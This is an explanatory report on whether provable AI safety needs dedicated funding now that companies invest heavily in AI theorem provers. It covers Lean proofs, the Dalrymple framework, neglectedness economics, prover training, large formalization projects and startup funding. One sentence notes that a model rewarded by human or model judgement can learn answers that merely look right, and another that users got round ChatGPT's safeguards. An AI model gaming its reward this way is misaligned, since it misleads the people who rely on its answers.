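# Is provable AI safety neglected when companies invest heavily in AI theorem proving?

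## What provable AI safety needs, and when a field counts as neglected

Provable AI safety, which its proponents also call guaranteed safe AI, is a research programme that seeks machine-checked mathematical proof that an AI system, or the software around it, stays within stated limits. Its methods come from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves a system meets a stated requirement in every case covered by a mathematical model of the system, whereas testing shows only what happened in the cases tried.

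Formal verification is decades old but remains rare because it is slow. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the well-known example of the seL4 microkernel (the core of an operating system). In 2009 it had 8,700 lines of C code, and proving them correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code.

AI may soon change that cost. Laboratories and startups now spend heavily on systems that find machine-checked proofs, mostly for mathematics and code, so a philanthropist or government agency might reasonably ask why anyone should still fund such work for safety. In 2025, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA, 2025) dropped a plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team for its safety programme because it expected the capabilities to arrive by default. Quinn Dougherty, who writes a newsletter on the field, warned in *July-October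 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* that venture capital in formal methods does not turn into AI security by default. Whether they disagree depends on what a proof of safety consists of and what it means to call a field neglected.

### A bank program and its proof

Suppose a bank wants a program in which no user can withdraw more than their balance. Lean is a proof assistant, that is, software in which people write statements and proofs and a machine checks them. In Lean the program and the requirement could look like this:

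```lean
def withdraw (balance amount : Nat) : Option Nat :=
  if amount ≤ balance then some (balance - amount) else none

theorem no_overdraft (balance amount rest : Nat)
    (h : withdraw balance amount = some rest) : amount ≤ balance
```

The first two lines are the program. It takes a balance and an amount, both natural numbers (whole numbers from zero up). If the amount is no larger than the balance, it returns the new balance; otherwise it returns nothing, which stands for a refusal. The remaining lines are the specification, a formal statement of what a system must or must not do. This one requires that whenever a withdrawal goes through and leaves some remainder, the amount was no larger than the balance.

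The proof considers two cases, which cover every possibility. If the amount is no larger than the balance, there is nothing left to show. If it is larger, the program refused the withdrawal, which contradicts the assumption that the withdrawal went through. The theorem therefore holds for infinitely many pairs of amounts and balances, whereas testing a million pairs would check only those pairs.

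The proof assistant Lean passes each finished proof to its kernel, the small part that checks every step and that users have to trust. According to the Lean Language Reference, Lean's official manual, the kernel only checks proofs, so a bug in the tools that helped find a proof cannot make a false theorem pass. Users therefore don't need to trust the person or program that found the proof.

AI systems called provers can help here by searching for proofs that a proof assistant will accept. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) explains that finding a proof is hard because the number of candidates grows exponentially with the length allowed, but a very small program can check whether a given proof is valid. The checker for MetaMath, another proof system, is 300 lines of Python. A prover can therefore be wrong most of the time and waste only computing time.

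In *You Can Formally Verify Your Smart Contract Today. Here's How*, a developer of verification tools describes working this way on smart contracts, programs that hold money on a blockchain. The warm-up exercise was a token ledger whose total supply must always equal the sum of all balances. An AI agent wrote the proof, which was about sixty lines long. The developer read the theorem statement carefully and relied on Lean to check the proof.

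The next, harder case was a vault that issues its own tokens in return for deposits, with the requirement that no user's action may lower the price of a token. The agent could not prove this, but found a sequence of transactions that breaks the requirement. When the last depositor leaves, rounding can leave one unit of money in the vault with no tokens outstanding. The next depositor then buys in at the opening rate of one to one, and the price drops. After the developer repaired the pricing formula, the agent proved the requirement in about 150 lines. A failed proof can therefore be useful too. The developer notes that these results apply to a description of the contract written in Lean, and that showing the deployed code behaves the same way is a separate job.

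### World model, specification and verifier

An AI system that acts in the world is much harder to describe precisely than a ledger. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the framework that most of the later discussion uses. It starts from the weakness of tests. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got round its safety precautions within a day. Testers can miss failures, and an adversary may be better at finding them. The paper therefore proposes a quantitative guarantee, built from three parts.

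The world model is a mathematical description of the system's surroundings and how its actions change them. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The certificate may be a full proof or something weaker, such as an upper limit on the probability of a violation. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10, with ad hoc testing at level 1 and a sound bound on the probability of failure at level 9. They count only levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees.

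A safety proof usually needs an explicit world model because safety usually depends on what happens after a program produces its output. The bank theorem did without one because it concerns only the program's inputs and outputs. One of the paper's examples is a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. Its specification is to reject any sequence that someone could use to make a pathogen or a toxin, and the world model it needs describes how molecular structure relates to disease. A proof assistant can check every step of reasoning from such a model, but it can't check whether the biology is correct.

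The bank example shows what happens when each part is wrong. If the verifier's kernel has a bug, or if somebody has slipped in an unproved assumption, the certificate may be attached to a false statement. The program might still be correct, but the certificate would not be evidence of that.

An error in the specification is harder to notice, because every check succeeds. If the bank's programmer had required that the balance never fall below zero, it would have sounded equivalent. But subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 minus 5 is 0. A program that pays out any sum a customer asks for, without checking the balance, meets that requirement, and the kernel will accept the proof. In the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, Lean's developers tell users to distinguish whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. Even a sensible specification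 covers only what its writer thought of. For example, *Theory Bank*, a bank contract for the proof assistant Isabelle, includes the requirement that the users' balances together never exceed what the bank holds, which the theorem about withdrawals doesn't address.

Provable safety also needs an accurate world model. The bank theorem assumes that withdrawals happen one at a time. But two cash machines might read the same balance of 100 at the same instant and each approve a withdrawal of 100, so the bank would pay out 200. The proof would still be correct, but its assumption would not hold for the real bank.

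Dalrymple and colleagues have a partial answer to this, which is to put the uncertainty into the guarantee. Suppose a proof covers *n* steps, and the world model has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong at each step. Then one should believe that the system will meet its specification in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If a world model had a one in a thousand chance of error at each step (an invented figure), the chance of no error would be about 90 percent after 100 steps and about 37 percent after 1,000. So a proof that is flawless relative to its model can still support only modest confidence over a long run. Some critics object that the world is too complicated to model. Proponents reply that any method of making AI safe relies on some beliefs about the world, and that a world model lets people inspect those beliefs.

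The trusted base is everything that must be right for a proof to mean what it seems to mean: the checker, the specification, the model and the assumptions. It tends to grow as a theorem is turned into a product. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that a proof about a Lean program requires trust only in the kernel, but anyone who extends the conclusion to the compiled program's behaviour must also trust the compiler. Assurance is the broader body of evidence and argument, including proofs, that justifies relying on a system in actual use. For the bank, it would include the theorem, some reason to think that the cash machines really do queue, and a record of who can change the code.

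### How to measure neglect

Whether a funder should pay for any of these parts is a question about the next unit of money. The usual tool is the framework of importance, tractability and neglectedness, which philanthropists use to compare causes. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines the three terms (under the names scale, solvability and neglectedness) so that they multiply to the quantity a donor cares about:

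$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra unit}} = \frac{\text{good done}}{\text{share solved}} \times \frac{\text{share solved}}{\text{proportional increase in resources}} \times \frac{\text{proportional increase in resources}}{\text{extra unit}}$$

The first factor, importance, is the good that solving the problem would do. The second, tractability, is how much of the problem a given proportional increase in resources, such as a doubling, would solve. The third, neglectedness, is the proportion by which one more unit would increase the field's resources, which is 1/*R* if the field already has relevant resources *R*.

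The formula is most useful when returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of resources adds the same benefit. The total benefit of resources *R* is *k* ln *R*, where *k* combines importance and tractability, and the benefit of one more unit is *k*/*R*. A field with ten times the resources offers a tenth of the return on the next unit.

Cotton-Barratt (2015) called the logarithmic pattern a law in *Part 4* of a series of essays on how to prioritise research, and reported that data on drug approvals and the history of research fit it. A companion essay by Cotton-Barratt gives a theoretical argument for it. The argument assumes a field with many separate problems whose difficulties spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, and whose benefits have little to do with their difficulty. People solve the easy problems first. Problems ten times as hard cost ten times as much and yield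 roughly the same benefit, so every tenfold increase in spending buys a similar amount of benefit.

The logarithmic rule is an approximation. In one of Cotton-Barratt's models, with 100 problems of rising difficulty and work on all of them in parallel, the return on the next unit after 1,000 units is about a quarter of what it was after 200, whereas under the logarithmic rule it would be a fifth. Cotton-Barratt also warns that the rule can break down near the beginning or end of a field, which matters for provable safety because work on some of its parts has barely begun. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that diminishing returns alone do not guarantee a better return in the more neglected field, since the constant *k* may be smaller there.

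Deciding what to count in *R* is harder. A company that builds a prover to win mathematics competitions may help AI safety without intending to. 80,000 Hours calls this indirect effort. It usually counts only direct effort in *R* and adjusts for indirect effort under tractability, but it also allows a weighted count if the weights are applied consistently. The weighted count suits this dispute better because the disagreement is about the weights.

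Here is an example with invented numbers. Safety funders spend 40 units a year each on proof search and world models, while companies spend 1,000 on AI theorem proving. Half of the companies' spending pays for proof search work that safety researchers would otherwise have had to pay for, but only 2 percent of it helps with world models.

| Part | Safety money | Commercial money that counts | *R* | Value of one more unit |
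|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof search | 40 | 500 (half of 1,000) | 540 | *k*/540 |
| World models | 40 | 20 (2% of 1,000) | 60 | *k*/60 |

If *k* is the same for both, one more unit does nine times as much for world models as for proof search, although safety funders spend the same on each. This result is sensitive to the weights. If a tenth of the commercial money counts towards world models instead of a fiftieth, *R* for world models rises to 140 and the advantage falls to a little under four. The result is just as sensitive to *k*, and if world models are nine times less tractable than proof search, the advantage disappears.

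Two cautions from 80,000 Hours apply here. Narrowly defined problems tend to look more pressing than broad ones, so dividing a field into small enough pieces can make parts of it look neglected. Neglect is also a good sign only when others stay away for bad reasons. World models might have few funders because the people who benefit from them don't pay for them, or because competent people have studied the problem and concluded that it can't be solved.

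### Substitutes and complements

The calculation of *R* treats each part separately. But a prover is of limited use without something worth proving, as is a specification that no one can prove anything about. Economists call such inputs complements, because each makes the other more valuable, as opposed to substitutes, which replace each other.

A commercial prover can be both a substitute for safety work and a complement to it. It substitutes for a prover that a safety group was planning to build. If the company's system finds the same proofs, a grant for the group's version has little additionality, meaning that it brings about little that would not have happened in time without it. The same prover complements the work of a group that writes specifications, because somebody can now use them.

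*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) gives the standard model for complements of this kind. It is named after the component, one of thousands, whose malfunction destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In the model, production consists of many tasks, and two mediocre workers cannot replace one good worker at any of them. The value of the output depends on the quality of the work on each task, multiplied together. The gain from improving one task is therefore proportional to the product of the other tasks' qualities, so it rises whenever another task improves.

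Apply this to provable safety. Let *p* be the probability that someone can find the proof, *s* the probability that the specification captures what people actually need, and *w* the probability that the world model is accurate enough. If the three are independent and all of them are necessary, the probability of success is

$$P = p \times s \times w$$

and raising *s* by a small amount raises *P* by *p* × *w* times that amount. Take invented numbers again. Let *w* be 0.5, and suppose a research project could raise *s* from 0.2 to 0.3. While provers are poor and *p* is 0.1, the project lifts the probability of success from 0.010 to 0.015, a gain of half a percentage point. Once provers are good and *p* is 0.9, the same project lifts it from 0.090 to 0.135, a gain of four and a half points. The work on the specification has become nine times as valuable and the people doing it have changed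 nothing. (That the answer is nine once more is an accident of the numbers.)

With good provers and *s* still at 0.2, the chance of success is only 9 percent, and perfecting the provers would raise it to 10 percent.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, find something similar for labour. When output depends on the qualities of tasks multiplied together, automating some tasks raises the value of the remaining bottlenecks and lets workers concentrate their time on them. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that reasoning about automation one task at a time is a mistake.

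Multiplying the three probabilities is a strong assumption, though. It implies that a project with one failed part is worth nothing, but the attempt to verify the vault exposed a design flaw before anyone had a proof. It also leaves out the possibility that progress in AI raises all three probabilities together. An AI system that is good at proofs may also be good at writing specifications, in which case it would substitute for the people who write them now.

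### The redundancy argument and its opposite

The case against further safety funding can be stated precisely in these terms as a redundancy argument with three premises and a conclusion.

1. *Finding proofs is the main cost.* The 20 person-years behind seL4 are the usual evidence. Tegmark and Omohundro divide the making of software that carries its own proof into four steps, which are discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, generating the code and generating the proof, and they call the last two the really hard ones.
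2. *Companies will supply provers that safety researchers can use.* Kleppmann finds it easy to imagine AI writing proofs with no human guidance within a few years. Since the kernel rejects bad proofs, researchers can use a company's prover without having to trust the company or its model.
3. *The other parts also have funders, or will become cheap.* Kleppmann expects writing a specification to be far quicker than writing a proof by hand. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to propose specifications, to criticise them and to find the cases in which two candidates differ, and they suggest that language models could write world models in the form of programs.
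4. *So further safety money changes little.* In the terms of the framework, *R* is already large or soon will be, and additionality is close to zero.

Others accept much of the forecast about provers but give the opposite advice. Companies aim their provers at what customers will buy, and Dougherty, in *How to solve secure program synthesis*, insists that proofs in mathematics differ from proofs about software. Once proofs are easy to produce, the main difficulty is deciding what to prove, describing the world and showing that the result applies to the system in use. Kleppmann also grants that the challenge will shift to the specification. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, would have the verifier check the answer and a human check the question, and suspects that people may never be able to delegate the choice of question. Few buyers pay for specifications, world models and assurance,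 so *R* stays small for this work. Because this work complements proof, every improvement in commercial provers increases what an additional unit of safety funding can achieve in it.

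## Automated theorem proving: how it works, what it has achieved and who pays for it

The redundancy argument and its opposite both depend on companies supplying provers good enough for safety work. By late 2026, companies had largely supplied provers good enough for mathematics. AI systems had written complete machine-checked proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and of a result in group theory whose original proof fills about 15,000 pages, and outsiders could buy models close to the one that wrote the Fermat proof. How much a safety funder can leave to these companies depends on why they build provers and on what terms they share them.

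### How developers train a prover

A prover today is usually a large language model trained to write proofs in a formal language such as Lean. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, in *Nature*) describes in detail how Google DeepMind trained its prover, AlphaProof. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) does the same for the prover of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

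Training requires far more problems than people have written in Lean, so developers use autoformalization, in which a language model translates problems from ordinary language into a formal one. DeepMind's team turned about a million problems into some 80 million formal statements by keeping many translations of each. Some translations were wrong, but this did little harm because AlphaProof could learn from either proving or disproving a statement. Such errors matter more in safety work, where a proof of the wrong statement is of very little use.

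The model then proposes proofs. Lean users usually build a proof from tactics, which are short commands such as "split this into two cases" or "simplify this equation", and Lean displays what is left to prove after each one. AlphaProof proposes one tactic at a time. It estimates which tactics are promising and how much of the proof is left, and explores a tree of possible continuations, much as DeepMind's earlier program AlphaZero explored moves in chess and Go. DeepSeek's prover writes a whole proof and submits it to Lean.

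Lean's verdict supplies the reward. In DeepSeek's training, a proof earned 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 if not. Each round took 256 problems and generated 32 attempts at each, or 8,192 proofs in all. The training method compares every attempt with the others at the same problem. In its usual form, attempt *i* with reward *r<sub>i</sub>* gets the score

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

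and training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. Suppose 4 of the 32 attempts succeed. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so each success scores about +2.6 and each failure about −0.4. The rare successes therefore pull hard on the model. If all 32 attempts fail, or all succeed, there is no difference between them and nothing to learn.

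This makes the choice of problems important. Ren and colleagues kept only problems that were hard for the model but that it could still solve. OpenAI had trained an early Lean prover on a similar principle, using a curriculum of statements. The prover solved some school competition problems and two problems adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

DeepSeek also made hard problems easier by breaking them up. A large general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V3, first worked out an argument in ordinary language. It then wrote an outline in Lean that stated each step but left out the proof. Take the claim that the square of an odd number leaves remainder 1 when divided by 8. An outline might look like this:

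```lean
theorem odd_square (n : Int) (h : n % 2 = 1) : n ^ 2 % 8 = 1 := by
  have h1 : ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1 := by sorry
  have h2 : ∀ k : Int, k * (k + 1) % 2 = 0 := by sorry
  have h3 : n ^ 2 % 8 = 1 := by sorry
  exact h3
```

The word `sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Step `h1` is that an odd number has the form 2*k* + 1. Step `h2` is that the product of two consecutive whole numbers is even. Step `h3` is the claim itself, which follows because *n*² equals 4*k*(*k* + 1) + 1, and since *k*(*k* + 1) is even, 4*k*(*k* + 1) is a multiple of 8.

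A much smaller model, with 7 billion parameters to DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion, then tried to fill each gap, using the earlier steps as premises for the later ones. When it filled every gap, the steps formed a complete proof. DeepSeek took a few hundred problems that the small model could solve only in pieces and combined each proof with the large model's informal reasoning. These combined examples were the first used to train the final prover's step-by-step reasoning. The separate steps also served as practice problems.

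The prover often failed to follow its own outline during reinforcement learning, so the team penalised proofs that left out the planned steps, at least early in training. They found that this improved accuracy, especially on complex theorems.

### Search at test time

A trained prover can also buy better results with more attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability *q*, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

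$$1-(1-q)^k$$

A prover that succeeds once in a thousand tries has a 63 percent chance of finding a proof within 1,000 tries and a better than 99.9 percent chance within 8,192. Trying many times works because Lean can check which attempt succeeded.

Real gains are smaller because some problems are beyond a given model. On MiniF2F, a standard set of competition-style problems, DeepSeek's large prover solved 61.9 percent of the test problems with one attempt each, 82.4 percent with 32 and 88.9 percent with 8,192. The last 6.5 percentage points took 256 times as many attempts. At the model's average of about 6,750 tokens (word fragments) per attempt, 8,192 attempts use about 55 million tokens on a single problem.

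AlphaProof can also keep learning during the test. It generates a great many variants of a hard problem, such as special cases and generalisations, and trains on them until it can solve the original. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest of the competition. A second DeepMind system solved the geometry problem, and their combined score was enough for a silver medal. But people had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the system needed days for problems that contestants had hours to solve.

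In April 2025, AI systems were still worse at formal proof than at ordinary mathematical reasoning. DeepSeek's large prover solved 49 of 658 problems from past Putnam competitions, the main undergraduate mathematics contest in the United States and Canada. The small version solved 13 that the large one missed, apparently because it had learned a trick for handling the sizes of finite sets. On 15 problems from a school competition, the large prover was given the answers and found formal proofs for 6, while DeepSeek-V3, working in ordinary language, found 8 of the answers unaided. Eight months later, the startup Axiom scored 12 out of 12 on the 2025 Putnam, according to *AXLE* (2026), a paper on the company's proof-checking service.

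### Fermat's Last Theorem and the enormous theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*<sup>n</sup> + *b*<sup>n</sup> = *c*<sup>n</sup> when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. A reviewer had found a gap in an earlier version, and repairing it took a year. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began a community effort to put a proof into Lean, which was expected to take years. In August 2026 Anthropic's model Claude put a proof into Lean in 11 days.

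Claude followed a simplified published version of Wiles's argument, so it did not have to discover the proof. Its work was to spell out every step and build up the large body of theory that the published version assumes. Dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics. They proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems that the final proof uses. An Anthropic researcher occasionally told the agents what to do next, for example to prove a particular theorem soon.

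Claude's first attempts failed, even though the agents could prove individual theorems. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), Columbia University's description of the platform that solved the problem, explains that the agents lost track of how results depended on each other and duplicated work. Prove2Me keeps a graph of theorem statements and their dependencies, so each agent can choose what to prove next. It also stores a plain-language description of each theorem, so agents can find and reuse each other's work. For projects of this size, organising the work had become as much of an obstacle as finding proofs.

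Anthropic has not published the cost, but the run produced about six billion output tokens. Anthropic considers the internal model it used roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, for which a price of $50 per million output tokens has been quoted. At that price, the output would cost $300,000, or a little over two cents for each of the 13 million lines of proof. Input tokens and staff time would add to that. At the seL4 team's pace, writing that many lines would take 1,300 person-years.

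That comparison makes Claude look better than it should, because its proof is long-winded. In a separate walk-through of the project, Anthropic counts about 10.5 million lines without generated boilerplate and admits that the code is not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept. The proof is also awkward to check. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, Buzzard says that his own machine ran out of memory. Anthropic had to lend him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory before he could confirm that the proof compiled.

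In October, Axiom finished a still larger project, a Lean formalization of the classification of finite simple groups, which is a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Over 24 days, Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents that wrote 43.1 million lines of Lean. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues count 715 papers and books behind the result. They have made the code public.

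The proof had to depart from the published record in 34 noteworthy places, most substantially in an argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Mathematicians had relied on this literature for decades, so machine checking can find gaps in arguments that experts accept. AI has made such checking practical at a scale that nobody would have attempted by hand.

### OpenAI's 722 papers

The Fermat and group-theory projects translated known proofs. OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 consisted of new proofs, in 722 papers on 372 open problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that an internal model produced them and that each result took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service.

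*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined the release within days. It classed 63 percent of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the model produced results on roughly 9 percent. One 199-page paper in the release showed that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously ruled out zeros in any strip of that kind. (The full Riemann hypothesis, which an AI-assisted proof settled the following month, puts all the nontrivial zeros at real part exactly 1/2.) The Lean statement of the 7/8 theorem is nine lines long, so a specialist can read it in minutes, though very few could referee the paper.

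Most of the release lacks that advantage. Buzzard estimates that around 45 percent of the papers have some Lean code, and in about 38 cases the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. Leech and colleagues count complete Lean certificates for 42 percent of the results. OpenAI has withdrawn three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three came with Lean code. A model that can find a proof in ordinary language doesn't always produce one in Lean as well, and a safety researcher needs the formal proof.

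### Who pays

The best-documented spending is by two startups, Axiom and Harmonic. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) lists both among a handful of companies that want AI to solve mathematical problems in provably correct ways. Harmonic, co-founded by Robinhood chief executive Vlad Tenev, makes a prover called Aristotle.

Sacra's analyst profile *Harmonic* covers Harmonic's early funding rounds, and *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification*, a Reuters story carried by KSL, covers its latest known round. The figures for Axiom come from two SiliconANGLE articles, *AI startup Axiom gets $64M to develop new knowledge with advanced mathematics* (2025) and *Verifiable AI startup Axiom raises $200M to prove AI-generated code is safe* (2026).

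| Date | Company | Sum | Valuation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Harmonic | $75 million | $325 million | Sacra |
| July 2025 | Harmonic | $100 million | about $900 million | Sacra |
| October 2025 | Axiom | $64 million | $300 million | SiliconANGLE |
| November 2025 | Harmonic | $120 million | $1.45 billion | KSL |
| March 2026 | Axiom | $200 million | $1.6 billion | SiliconANGLE |
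| 2024 to 2026 | Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, on theorem proving | unknown | not applicable | none |

Together, the two startups had raised $559 million in about a year and a half. According to Axios, Nvidia joined Harmonic's last round in January 2026. The whole sum should not go into *R* for proof search, because the companies may not have spent all of it and neither spends only on finding proofs.

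The large laboratories' total spending is unknown, but the cost of running a finished model is easier to estimate. Leech and colleagues guess very roughly that each of OpenAI's results cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If the failures cost as much as the successes, 4,000 attempts would cost $400,000 to $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 for each problem with a result. This leaves out the zeta-function paper, which did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure. In August OpenAI had published ten other proofs of long-open problems and said each cost under $2,000. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems it had spent that much on and failed to solve.

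These sums are small compared with the startups' funding. The larger cost is training the models, but the laboratories train them for many purposes at once, so an outsider can't tell how much of that cost to count as spending on theorem proving. It hardly matters to a funder whether the total is hundreds of millions or billions, because either would make a small grant for a new general-purpose mathematical prover look redundant.

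### Why they pay

One motive for this investment is the training signal. When developers reward a model based on the judgement of a person or another model, it can learn to produce answers that look right, whereas a kernel accepts only valid proofs, apart from rare bugs in the kernel. According to SiliconANGLE, Axiom feeds its checked proofs back into training, and according to Sacra, Harmonic's system creates and solves its own problems in a loop. Carina Hong, Axiom's founder, calls mathematics "the perfect sandbox for building superintelligence". Proof checking may also help with ordinary research. Anthropic has noticed that Claude seems to use partial Lean proofs to test its ideas while it works on new results.

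A company with this motive will keep improving its prover even if nobody buys proofs. But it needs only hard, varied problems, and it gains nothing extra from statements that accurately describe a real system. It also doesn't need to let outsiders use the prover.

Prestige is a second motive. Mathematics has famous problems and public contests with clear results, which help a company attract investors and staff. Axiom's lead investor, Menlo Ventures, highlighted the startup's perfect Putnam score and noted that only five people had matched it in the last century. Axiom has also published mathematical papers with formal certificates in peer-reviewed journals. A company seeking prestige has a reason to publish its finished proofs, but not necessarily the system that found them.

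Companies also hope to sell products based on theorem proving. At its launch, Axiom hoped to apply its work in financial services, aircraft and chip design, and trading. By March 2026, Menlo Ventures was presenting the company mainly as a way to verify AI-written code. Harmonic's target customers include chip designers, trading firms and makers of safety-critical software, and in October 2026 it extended Aristotle to C programs and chip designs in Verilog. Much of this still depended on future demand. According to Sacra, Axiom had no revenue when it raised its second funding round.

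Sacra also sees a risk that OpenAI, Google and others will build the same abilities into general-purpose models and turn specialised provers into a commodity. That would hurt Harmonic's investors, though anyone who needs proofs would benefit. The Fermat project makes this outcome plausible, since a general-purpose model did the work.

### What outsiders can use

In early December 2026 the main options for a safety researcher looked like this:

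| System | What it does | Who can use it | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | finds proofs | anyone, by downloading the model | free, but users supply the computing |
| Aristotle | finds proofs | anyone who signs up | by usage |
| Claude | finds proofs, among many other tasks | subscribers and business customers | subscription or by usage |
| Prove2Me | coordinates people and agents on large proofs | open platform | unknown |
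| AXLE | checks Lean proofs | anyone | free |
| Model behind OpenAI's October papers | finds proofs | only OpenAI when the papers appeared | not for sale at that time |

Harmonic opened Aristotle to everyone in January 2026. In *Aristotle's waitlist is gone*, a discussion on the Lean community's forum, Sharpe (2026) found it faster than a human user at filling gaps in simple proofs, though the results were inelegant. Harmonic (2026) now offers it through a website, a command line and an interface for other programs. Axiom's AXLE, which has served over 500 million requests, lets people check proofs without installing Lean. This is convenient for small groups, but it does not replace a prover.

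Consumer AI subscriptions can already support substantial work on formal proofs. In a small experiment, Anthropic's researchers used three personal Claude Max plans together with Prove2Me. In three days, the agents produced a formal proof of Vinogradov's three primes theorem, which states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Anthropic also offers outside researchers credits and discounts, and grants for larger projects, which could include improvements to Lean or Mathlib.

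The best systems tend to stay inside the companies for a while. OpenAI used an unreleased model for its October papers and published only ten of the prompts, along with ten short summaries of the model's reasoning. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports the researchers' objections. OpenAI said it was working to release the model. It had been more open with its ten proofs in August, whose Lean files Quartz (2026) describes as complete and available under a permissive licence. Those files help other mathematicians build on the results, but a researcher who wants to prove a new statement needs access to a prover.

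A delay of some months is tolerable for most safety work, and the Fermat model was only about as strong as one that Anthropic sells. The second premise therefore holds for mathematical proof, although a run on the scale of the Fermat project would use up the whole budget of many small research groups. Paying for computing could still have high additionality for these groups, even where paying a team to build another prover would not. ARIA's decision in 2025 not to fund a dedicated machine-learning team looks reasonable on this evidence.

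Confidential work is harder to serve because a laboratory verifying its own security software, or a government checking a weapons-related system, may not want to send the code and specification to another company. Either can run DeepSeek's prover on its own machines, but that model dates from April 2025. A funder who wanted to support proof search directly might do more good by keeping a strong prover openly available than by trying to outdo the companies.

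## From mathematics to software: what commercial verification proves about code

By the autumn of 2026, companies had begun to use their provers on ordinary software. In October, Anthropic and the startup Theorem published proofs about code from 123 open-source libraries, the security firm Zellic published a proof about a program for PC processors, and a new company announced $70 million to build tools for such proofs. Software is much more relevant to AI safety than Fermat's Last Theorem, since every AI system runs on software and some systems may attack it. But proving things about software differs from proving theorems, and most of the October proofs establish only that programs don't crash.

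### How a program differs from a theorem

A theorem about prime numbers relies on definitions that mathematicians settled long ago, but to prove anything about a program, people first need a mathematical definition of what it does, which computer scientists call its semantics. This definition has to match the machine's behavior, including its oddities. In C, for example, adding 1 to the largest unsigned 64-bit number gives 0, not a larger number as in ordinary arithmetic.

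Some programming languages, including Python, have no precise definition. Andrews and Zhang (2026) point out in *Formalizing CPython* that Python's manual covers normal use but leaves many odd cases open. In practice, Python is defined by the behavior of CPython, the C program that runs almost all Python code. They had Anthropic's Opus 5.5 copy CPython's functions into Lean line by line and test each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. By November, a second AI agent had reviewed and accepted 4,071 functions. The work came to 613,318 lines of Lean and covered 16 percent of CPython. It also produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for flaws that let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. Lean checks the proofs about the copies, but only the tests and reviews provide evidence that the copies match CPython.

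Programs also repeat steps, often an unknown number of times, so a proof can't go through the repetitions one by one. This C function copies `n` bytes from one place in memory to another:

```c
void copy(char *dst, const char *src, size_t n) {
  size_t i = 0;
  while (i < n) {
    dst[i] = src[i];
    i = i + 1;
  }
}
```

Suppose `dst` has room for 64 bytes, and the function must never write past the end. The proof needs an invariant, a statement that is true every time the program reaches a given point. At the top of this loop, *i* ≤ *n* works. It is true at the start, when *i* is 0. The loop body runs only when *i* < *n*, so *i* + 1 ≤ *n* and the invariant is still true after *i* increases by 1. Every write is therefore at a position below *n*, and the requirement holds as long as *n* is at most 64.

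Because of that last condition, all code that calls this function needs a proof that it never requests more than 64 bytes. That proof may require further invariants and put further conditions on the code's own callers. In a real system, such obligations can spread through thousands of functions. If a programmer later shrinks the buffer to 32 bytes, the function stays the same, but the proof for every caller must be rechecked.

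Tools can do part of this work. The programming language Dafny has a built-in verifier that passes many logical steps to an automatic solver. According to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), users often still have to supply loop invariants and other hints, which most programmers have never learned to write.

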